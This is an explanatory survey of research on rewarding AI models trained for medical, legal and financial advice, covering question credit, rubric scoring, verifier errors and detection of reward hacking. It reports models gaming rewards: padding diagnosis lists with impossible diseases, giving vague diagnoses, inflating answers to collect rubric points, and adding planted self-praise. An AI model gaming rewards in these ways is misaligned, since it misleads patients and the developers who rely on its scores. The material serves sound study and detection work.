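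Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which answers matter. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of no serious illness, a 40 per cent chance of moderate illness and a 10 per cent chance of an emergency, and that a finding is present in 5, 20 and 90 per cent of patients in these groups. If the finding is absent, entropy falls by 0.21 and the agent earns credit. If it is present, the chance of an emergency rises to 46 per cent, but entropy rises by 0.04, so the agent loses credit for the more important answer. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge the general problem and suggest rewarding questions according to how likely they are to change the best action.

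Zou and colleagues mark a question +1 if the reply reveals something new and −1 if it does not, then shift credit within the conversation from useless questions to useful ones. With three useful questions and one useless one, each useful question gains a third of a unit and the useless one loses a whole unit. This method, combined with similar marks for how well the agent updated its beliefs, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MediQ from 50.5 to 61.25 per cent. *ProMed* (2025) uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a fact adds across all the combinations of other facts the agent might already have, so facts that are informative only together also receive credit.

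Li and colleagues compare questions directly:

1. The agent proposes four questions at the same point in a consultation.
2. The simulated patient answers all four from the full record.
3. A separate model estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer.
4. Each question gets credit relative to the other three, by the same formula that GRPO uses for whole answers.

Only one of the questions continues the consultation, but the agent learns from all four. Average accuracy rose to 63.1 per cent with a third fewer questions, compared with 58.7 per cent for training on the final diagnosis alone. A short consultation is therefore not necessarily careless, and the number of questions is a weak measure of safety unless one also knows what the agent asked. The method needs the full record and the correct diagnosis, which are available in training but not when a real patient arrives.

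### Too much credit, and too little

The right weight for the credit, λ, depends on the task. In the dosing task, a useful answer reduces entropy by about 0.33, so λ has to be at least 0.09 for the credit to offset the penalty for asking a question. Murphy and Saenz tested values above and below this threshold. The best policy asks about 2.8 questions.

| Dosing task | Average value | Questions | Ended after one question |
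|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.022 | 2.8 | 74% |
| λ = 0 (final reward only) | −0.012 | 1.4 | 91% |
| λ = 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.2 | 93% |
| λ = 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.7 | 62% |
| λ = 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.1 | 31% |

At λ = 0.2, the agent asked far too many questions. Even before subtracting the penalty for questions, its decisions scored about the same as those of the agent trained on the final reward alone (0.032 and 0.030), so the extra questions did little to improve them. Murphy and Saenz consider λ = 0.1 the best calibrated because its average number of questions is close to the best policy's. But if 62 per cent of consultations ended after one question, the others must have averaged more than five, so the average combines consultations that were too short with others that were too long.

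Murphy and Saenz classify the behaviour of the agent trained on the final reward alone as exploiting the reward, because it chose aggressive treatment on little evidence. They found that training an agent with a weight of 0.03 did not correct the lack of questions. But these two agents, which asked the fewest questions, had the highest average values under the reward Murphy and Saenz wrote, slightly above the agent with λ = 0.1. Asking questions can help only a little in this task, since even the best policy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075.

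In the refill task, the agent first learned to question carefully by imitating worked examples. Further training on the final reward raised the average value from 0.318 to 0.431, but it reduced the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3 and the value for high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032. Giving credit for informative questions protected high-risk patients early in training, but the value for these patients had fallen to 0.043 by the end.

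Later training can also fail to make up for cases missing from the worked examples. When the researchers removed all high-risk cases from the examples for the diagnosis task, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. When they kept 30 per cent of those cases, the agent chose emergency treatment in 21 per cent of attempts. Training with credit then improved the average result for high-risk patients from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share of these patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best policy fell from 100 to 14 per cent. The test used 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk.

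The dosing and refill results, like this attempted repair, come from single runs of one small model. The simulated patients have only yes-or-no findings and always answer correctly, and no clinical expert has validated the utilities. The experiments show that a correct final reward can teach hasty questioning, but not how often this would happen with real patients or larger models.

### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

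In a related experiment, agents found ways to earn credit for the diagnosis itself. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 959 pathology cases. It first lists up to ten possible diseases and requests tests, then receives simulated results and gives a final diagnosis. A larger Qwen model judges whether the list contains the correct disease. If that disease is in place i on a list of n, the reward is

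exp(−i/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−n/τ)]

where τ controls how quickly the reward falls with rank. With τ = 0.8, the value used for the first list, the correct disease earns 0.71 in first place on a list of five, 0.20 in second and 0.005 in fifth. Extending the list to ten lowers the reward for first place by only about 0.001, so padding costs almost nothing. It can still pay, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If three of four lists miss the disease, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 even with the disease in fifth place, provided the lists score the same otherwise.

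The model learned two tricks. It added rare diseases to every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex, and it gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. Hua and colleagues added two checks to the judge's instructions:

- *Conflict detection* looks for diagnoses that contradict the true one or basic medical knowledge, or that do not exist.
- *Differential-as-mirror* compares each diagnosis with the alternatives discussed in the original case report. A diagnosis that fits most of them is too vague.

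A list that fails either check loses its reward for the diagnosis and a further 0.3.

Nobody has measured how well these checks work, because the team did not train a version without them. Their comparison of rewards varied only the ranking formula. When any correct entry earned 1, lists averaged 9.6 diseases and accuracy on the final diagnosis was 31.4 per cent. With the final version of the formula, lists averaged 7.4 diseases and accuracy rose to 38.2 per cent. Only 384 of the training cases came with a list of alternatives, so the check for vagueness had nothing to compare with in the other 60 per cent. The trained model also still gave vague answers. For an eyelid tumour that was Kaposi sarcoma, its first list included "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic epithelial tumor" but not the correct disease.

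These tricks worked because the judge gave credit to lists that did not deserve it. A stricter judge could correct that, but it would not help Murphy and Saenz's agent, because their program already scored every decision correctly and the fault was in how the agent reached its decisions.

### Dividing the work between programs and preferences

Murphy and Saenz expect future medical training to combine rule-based and preference-based scoring. Programs would check dose calculations, contraindications, drug interactions, monitoring and whether the agent had gathered the minimum information. Human preferences would cover communication, the expression of uncertainty, and trade-offs that depend on what patients or clinicians want. Murphy and Saenz did not train any model on preferences, so their experiments do not test this proposal.

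Combining rule-based checks with raters' judgments works well for a patient on an anticoagulant who asks about ibuprofen. If she has listed her medicines, a program can detect the interaction. If she hasn't, the interaction check finds nothing wrong, and her safety depends on the check for minimum information. This can be a simple rule that the model must ask about other medicines before recommending ibuprofen. Raters can then judge whether the warning is clear and kind.

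Acute chest pain is harder, because the information needed depends on the answers so far. In the simulation, the best policy stopped at the right time because every probability and utility was known, which is not true in a hospital. A fixed list of compulsory questions would be easy to check but could bring back the over-questioning seen in the dosing task.

Preference ratings are also a poor way to score how a model expresses uncertainty, since raters sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer. If the true diagnosis later becomes known, a program can check part of this by comparing the model's stated probabilities with the diagnoses. Of the patients given a 20 per cent chance of a heart attack, about 20 per cent should turn out to have had one.

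Trade-offs are the hardest to assign. The proposal leaves them to preferences, but any program that rewards an agent for stopping at the right time already includes them. In these experiments, they are the 0.03 penalty for each question and the utilities of treating, admitting or sending home each kind of patient. Clinicians and patients would have to agree on those numbers before a program could apply them.

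## Training on incomplete checklists

Murphy and Saenz could calculate the value of every decision because they had invented the patients. Nobody can do that for a real consultation, so developers train on rubrics, which always leave something out. In two studies from 2026, researchers trained models on large collections of medical rubrics. In both, rubric scores rose while the answers appeared to get worse on other measures. The researchers attributed this to missing criteria in one study and to adding up points in the other.

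### Verifier errors that grow during training

A misleading rubric score can come from a verifier error or from a gap in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure the two separately.

The team, at Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, with rubrics from a large machine-written collection called RubricHub. One copy had a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The two runs were otherwise identical. A second pair of runs used science questions. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to answers to 300 test prompts. The team then calculated

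exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 0.40. Counting only new credits shows what the model has recently learned from training.

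| Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The panel found that by the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria the answers did not meet. The rate rose by about as much when the team trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

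The weak verifier had looked better before training, when it agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria, compared with 92.1 per cent for the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues report that 10.3 per cent of all its verdicts were false positives and 6.8 per cent were false negatives. Since the untrained model's answers met only about a quarter of the criteria, the verifier accepted roughly 14 per cent of unmet criteria and rejected roughly a quarter of met ones. J, the average lead of a right answer over a wrong one, was therefore about 0.6. Misreading the reported percentages as error rates for unmet and met criteria would give 0.83.

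The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the strong verifier and 76.3 for the weak one. The strong verifier matched the experts as well as the panel did, so some of its 15 to 21 per cent "exploitation" may be the panel's mistakes. The rise from 39 to 65 per cent is harder to attribute to those mistakes, because the panel stayed the same throughout.

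The weakly supervised model lost some of its early improvement but kept most of it. Its score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. That is a loss of about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as 25 per cent. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The team had GPT-5.4 explain why the verifier was wrong in each of 53,447 cases and sorted the explanations into three groups. One rubric criterion requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cells do in pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how a verifier could wrongly accept each kind of failure.

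| Failure | Share of cases | Answer that the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells do," with no mention of dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes during pregnancy" |

The strong verifier made about one seventh as many errors, with the different kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can reduce the most common kind by splitting compound criteria, though each part then earns points on its own.

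Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write ten answers, and compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more closely the model already follows the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak verifiers' scores gave no signal to stop. However, because the measure relies on the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

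### What the rubric did not ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing the untrained model with the final model from the strong medical run. The three panel models judged answers to 500 prompts twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The same three models judged both times, so a more accurate verifier would not have removed the conflict.

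The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics partly explain this. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The share met rose most for disclaimers, such as advice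 to consult a doctor, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. For specific medical statements, which take more knowledge, it rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician can list ten things that a good answer about chest pain should mention, but not every false or distracting sentence that a model might add. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that a quality left out of the objective will decline when it trades off against one that is included, as concision does against completeness.

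A better verifier still helped. By GPT-5.4's scores, given without a rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak verifier and by 0.95 in the one with the strong verifier. If the rubric caused the loss that remained with the strong verifier, then verifier errors caused more than half of the loss with the weak one. But the team trained each version only once and did not test whether adding penalties to the rubrics would have prevented the loss.

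### How cheap criteria outweigh a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but blames the weighted sum. As with the sodium bicarbonate dose, an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the loss with easy ones. Suppose a woman has had crushing chest pain for an hour, and her rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
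|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Says that this may be a heart attack | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other possible causes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | 4 | No | Yes |
| Advises on diet and smoking | 4 | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum | | 14/27 = 0.52 | 17/27 = 0.63 |

The long answer wins although it never sends her to hospital. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and to give a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

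grouped reward = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

W is the total weight of a group, ignoring minus signs. S is 1 if the answer meets all of the group's positive criteria and commits none of the faults the group penalises, and 0 otherwise. If the first two criteria above form one group and the other three form another, the short answer still gets 14/27, or 0.52, but the long answer gets only 13/27, or 0.48.

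Grouping also changes how much one improvement is worth relative to another. Suppose a model mentions a heart attack in 90 per cent of its answers and an ambulance in 20 per cent, independently. Under the weighted sum, where the ambulance has a weight of 10 and the heart attack a weight of 4, a small increase in how often the model mentions the ambulance raises the average score 2.5 times as much as the same increase for the heart attack. Under grouping, meeting one criterion raises the score only when the answer also meets the other, so the increase for the ambulance raises the average score 4.5 times as much (0.9 against 0.2).

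Points still add up across groups, so an answer can miss an emergency and score well. One of the paper's rubrics concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria form four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group but passes the others scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. Giving zero to any answer that misses the emergency would prevent the high score, but the method does not do so.

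The researchers had a language model rewrite each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. They then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, usually three times for each version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results for *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's criteria for single conversations, and *appropriateness*, the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The training rubrics did not include the consensus criteria.

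| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
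| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Rewritten groups plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained this way replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which is that a referral should not be buried in a wordy answer. The model trained on rewritten groups replied with 5,277 characters and met both. On average, grouping recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points, leaving the model 17.3 points below where it started. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, falling from 62.5 to 29.5 with the weighted sum and to 45.8 with rewritten groups.

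A reader who saw only the coverage column would conclude that training had worked. Gunjal and colleagues used that kind of score to report their gains from rubric training, so they could have missed a similar loss in their models.

### Missing criteria or the weighted sum?

The best evidence against the weighted sum is the row with the original criteria in groups, where appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9 even though the criteria's wording did not change. A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 cases suggests why. Naming one more checklist item, without discussing it, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100 but did not raise the grouped score. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

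But grouping changed how the judge read the answer as well as the formula. The judge now decided whether everything in a group held, instead of giving a verdict on each criterion. This may have made it stricter or more attentive to the answer as a whole. The researchers did not isolate the effect of the formula, which would have meant multiplying separate verdicts in code. Two of their other results suggest that the way the judge reads matters. A single mark for the whole checklist did as well as rewritten groups. Groups with partial credit, which scored 36.3, also did as well, so the all-or-nothing rule is not essential.

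Changing the weights should also have helped if easy criteria were outweighing important ones. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5 per cent of the total, and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight. If all the weights had been equal before, this would have raised the critical criteria's share of the total weight to about 38 per cent. Appropriateness did not improve. Perhaps the critical criteria were too hard for a small model to learn however heavily they were weighted, or perhaps the rubrics did not include what the physicians' criteria measure.

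The last two rows of the table support the second possibility, which is Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding one criterion, which requires the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the weighted sum and by 6.3 with rewritten groups. They point out that this criterion is nearly the same as the physician criteria in the test, so some of the gain comes from training on what the test measures. Still, adding the criterion recovered nearly as much as using a new aggregation method, and doing both recovered 17.1 points.

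Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A rubric with no criteria about excess does not discourage the model from adding material, and a weighted sum rewards each addition. Developers can correct both problems at once. Neither study shows that the problem affects all rubrics, because both took their medical rubrics from RubricHub. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding faults, compared with 8.6 per cent in the RubricHub sample. The effect also varies by subject. On a separate test of appropriateness, training with the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing.

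*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* got its best medical result by fine-tuning the model on sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score, instead of using reinforcement learning. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, with a HealthBench score of 35.1, about the same as with rewritten groups. Choosing good answers with a rubric thus did no visible harm to appropriateness, while 300 steps of reinforcement learning against a rubric did. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA.

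### Training on one class of criteria at a time

A few months earlier, Amazon researchers had proposed a different alternative to the weighted sum. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness, and communication quality. The model trains on one class for a full pass through the data before moving to the next, so during the accuracy stage it can't make up for a wrong dose by listing more causes.

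They trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000.

| Parameters | Weighted sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but appear at every model size. Each figure is an average over five runs. The order of the classes also mattered. When the team tried each class on 30 per cent of the data before choosing the next one, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.746. If they used the test conversations to make those choices, that score is too high.

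Lan and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem about variance. Averaging several scores evens them out, so a group of answers differs less on the total than on any one class. If each class has variance σ², no two classes have a correlation above ρ, and class m carries a share β_m of the weight, then

variance of the total < σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × (β₁² + β₂² + … + β_M²)]

With five equal classes and ρ = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.44σ². In the paper's data, the variance was 0.10 for the total and 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. But GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so shrinking all score differences within a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. The smaller variance can explain the gains only if something else, such as noise in the judge's verdicts, does not shrink with it.

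The method also still uses a weighted sum within each class, and its completeness stage still rewards every extra item. Its gains were measured with HealthBench's rubrics, and in the other two studies this kind of score rose while appropriateness or overall quality fell. To show that alternation avoids this, the team would need to compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric.

### How much the judges simply disliked length

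Answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong medical run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, but the instructions for judges working without a rubric did not favour long answers. These judges had to rate concision as one of five qualities and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Their correctness rating also depended on length, because it was based on the number of errors. An answer with one or two false claims scored 5 out of 7, and one with five or more scored 1. An answer with 2 errors in 20 claims would therefore score far higher than one with 5 errors in 50, although a tenth of the claims are wrong in both.

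When the model met more of the criteria that reward inclusion, its answers to the same prompt tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The number of false claims seems to have risen mainly because the answers made more claims overall. The fall in correctness therefore does not show that the model's individual claims became less reliable, although a patient may still be worse off with five false claims than with two.

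The reversal was also much weaker where answers grew less. On HealthBench conversations, the same model's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Among the 718 pairs where a majority of both panels had a preference, the judges without a rubric chose the untrained model 57 per cent of the time.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models judged pairs of answers without a rubric, again with instructions to consider unnecessary length. The table shows the percentage of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

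| Comparison | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, against the weighted sum | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Medicine, against rewritten groups | 33.1% | 80.2% |
| Science, against the weighted sum | 1.2% | 90.3% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek-V4-Pro giving more weight to completeness than to brevity, and GPT-5.6-luna doing the opposite. The judges also differ on whether grouping repaired the medical model or only limited the damage.

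The researchers argue that length did not cause the fall in appropriateness, since halving the limit made answers 42 per cent shorter and barely changed the score. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In runs with a KL penalty strong enough to keep answers short, appropriateness fell much less. With the weighted sum, answers of 4,100 characters scored 49.3 for appropriateness, though coverage reached only 28.4. With rewritten groups and a lighter penalty, answers of 4,900 characters scored 48.0, and coverage reached 30.5. These runs cannot isolate the effect of length, because the penalty restrains every kind of change, but they suggest that length contributed more than the researchers allow.

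A fairer test gave two trained models the same limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge, chose the answer from the model trained with rewritten groups over the one from the model trained with the weighted sum in 83 per cent of the medical pairs where it picked a winner. Based on that judge's judgments, grouping therefore improved something besides length.

No clinician graded the trained models' answers in either study. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them, and its agreement with physicians (0.62) was slightly below the physicians' agreement with one another (0.65). The fall was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but only 8.2 with a model from the same Doubao family as the training judge. Scores fell under every judge, so the direction of the change is a safer conclusion than its size. To learn whether patients would be worse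 off, clinicians would have to compare answers from before and after training, including some cut to the same length, without knowing which were which.

### Planting a known fault in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues could only infer when hacking began, because real judges have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias instead. Their training reward was

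reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on HealthBench and on a set of general instructions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell.

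| HealthBench training | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so only self-praise made it worse than before. Self-praise also took the longest to appear and would not have shown up in a trial run of 400 steps. Wang and colleagues found that a feature spread sooner if good answers already tended to contain it early in training, because the ordinary reward then reinforced it too. This pattern held across the six runs in which hacking occurred. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for medical rubrics, because good answers contain extra facts and disclaimers more often than self-praise, so those features would spread sooner.

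The team also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, generates a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how often that feature occurs, and narrows down the step at which it spread. The better version found the change in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

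Moya and colleagues proved that no one can tell from a training record alone whether accepted answers are wrong. The agent's success is consistent with this proof because the agent also uses outside knowledge, namely that self-praise does not improve medical advice. That knowledge is enough to catch crude tricks. It helps less when a reply about a baby's fever grows by one plausible paragraph at a time, because only someone who knows what the parent needs can tell which paragraphs to cut.

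## The comparison in law, finance and other professions

Physicians had to write the medical rubrics, but legislatures have already written many of the rules in law and tax. These written rules help a program check calculations and citations. They help less with words such as "reasonable", which someone has to interpret in each case.

### A tax question with one open term

Suppose an engineer owns all the shares in a US company. In one year the company earns $1,000,000 before paying her, and it pays her a salary of $700,000. She asks a model how much federal income tax the company owes.

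Section 162(a)(1) of the Internal Revenue Code lets a company deduct "a reasonable allowance for salaries". The corporate tax rate is 21 per cent. If the whole $700,000 salary is reasonable, the tax is 0.21 × $300,000 = $63,000. If only $400,000 is reasonable, the rest may count as a disguised dividend, which the company cannot deduct. The tax would then be 0.21 × $600,000 = $126,000.

A program can check the rate, the multiplication and the cited provision, but not whether the owner's $700,000 salary is reasonable. Even judges use different tests for that. The federal appeals court in Chicago has considered whether an outside investor would be satisfied with the return left after paying the salary. The one in San Francisco has weighed several factors, including the owner's role and the pay at similar companies.

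One answer says the company owes $63,000. Another gives the same figure but warns that the tax could double if the authorities challenge the salary, and advises her to collect evidence of what similar engineers earn. If the key is $63,000, an exact-match program gives both answers full marks. If the key comes from a court that accepted only $400,000, the program marks both wrong, even though the second answer warned of that result.

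Programs do well when the rules need no interpretation. In 2020, Holzenberger and colleagues translated edited versions of nine sections of the US tax code into a program that solved all their test cases. For the engineer's case, a person would have to give the program one more input, the reasonable salary.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the 21 per cent rate a rule and "reasonable" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", a judge decides afterwards what was excessive.

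Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they are the better investment when similar cases come up often. Suppose a rule costs $50,000 to write and $10 per case to apply, while a standard costs $5,000 to write and $500 per case to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall at the 92nd case.

Kaplow was writing about laws, but the distinction also fits the scoring of answers. A program or a rubric fixes in advance what counts. A rater who picks the better of two answers decides what matters after reading them. A check on the corporate tax rate works for every company, so it soon repays the cost of writing it. A rubric for one client's dispute may be useful for only one prompt. For the engineer's question, the work could be divided like this:

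| Part of the answer | Suitable way to score it |
|---|---|
| Tax rate and arithmetic | Program |
| Whether the cited provision exists and was in force that year | Program with a dated copy of the law |
| Whether the provision supports the claim | Rubric |
| Whether the answer covers the facts that courts consider | Rubric |
| Whether the salary is reasonable | Judgement of several tax lawyers |
| Whether the owner can follow the advice | Preferences of clients |

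LLM judges change Kaplow's calculation because they make a standard cheap to apply. But a model's verdict lacks the authority of a court's decision, which settles what is reasonable for the parties. The verdict only predicts what a court would decide, and it may be wrong.

### What experts agree on

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 500 legal and 600 financial questions, with 19,356 criteria for scoring the answers. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. *PRBench* uses the same scoring formula as HealthBench.

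The rubrics often turn a standard into a rule. One question concerns how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell investments. An answer earns 10 points if it gives at least three numerical early warning triggers. No law or formula requires three, but a grader can count triggers more easily than judge whether they are adequate. On this criterion, an answer with three poor triggers can score 10 points more than one with two well-chosen triggers.

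Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. First, independent experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9 per cent of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. Then two experts graded the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

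If each expert marked half of the criteria as met, this means they gave the same verdict about 79 per cent of the time, even though they had accepted nearly all the criteria. Asking experts whether they accept a criterion someone else wrote is also a fairly easy test. A harder one would be to have two lawyers separately write rubrics for the same question and compare them.

Experts in law and finance, like physicians, therefore often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Their agreement was no worse than in medicine, though, with a macro-F1 of 0.81, near the top of the range found among physicians. Akyürek and colleagues combine law and finance in these figures, so it is unclear from them whether open legal terms cause more disagreement than financial ones.

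*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement. The team, at NVIDIA, collected 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, but none in law. Each task took a professional 10 to 20 hours, including writing the criteria and grading three models' reports. During this work, reviewers flagged 41.4 per cent of the criteria for improvement. When two other experts regraded 1,127 verdicts, Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two graders, was 0.912.

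One likely reason is that many of these criteria require a report to state a particular fact, for example that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The two projects also used different tasks, answers and statistics, so the gap does not show that financial analysts agree with each other more than lawyers do.

### What model graders get wrong

LLM judges agreed with the PRBench experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI's o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the two experts, compared with 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The performance of GPT-OSS-120B, the judge chosen for ProfBench, varied widely by field, with a macro-F1 of 0.90 in physics, 0.72 in finance and 0.69 in chemistry.

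Wang and colleagues examined cases in which this judge and the experts disagreed, and describe three kinds of error:

- *Missing an equivalent statement.* The judge rejects an answer that makes the required point in other words.
- *Treating something implied as stated.* One criterion required a report to define a formula. The report only used it in a calculation, and the judge accepted that.
- *Failing to combine separate passages.* A report named its solvent at the start and described the reaction later. The judge looked only at the description and decided that the solvent was missing.

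The medical verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also often treated implied statements as explicit. Failing to combine passages could be a serious problem in law, because contracts often define a term in one clause and use it many pages later.

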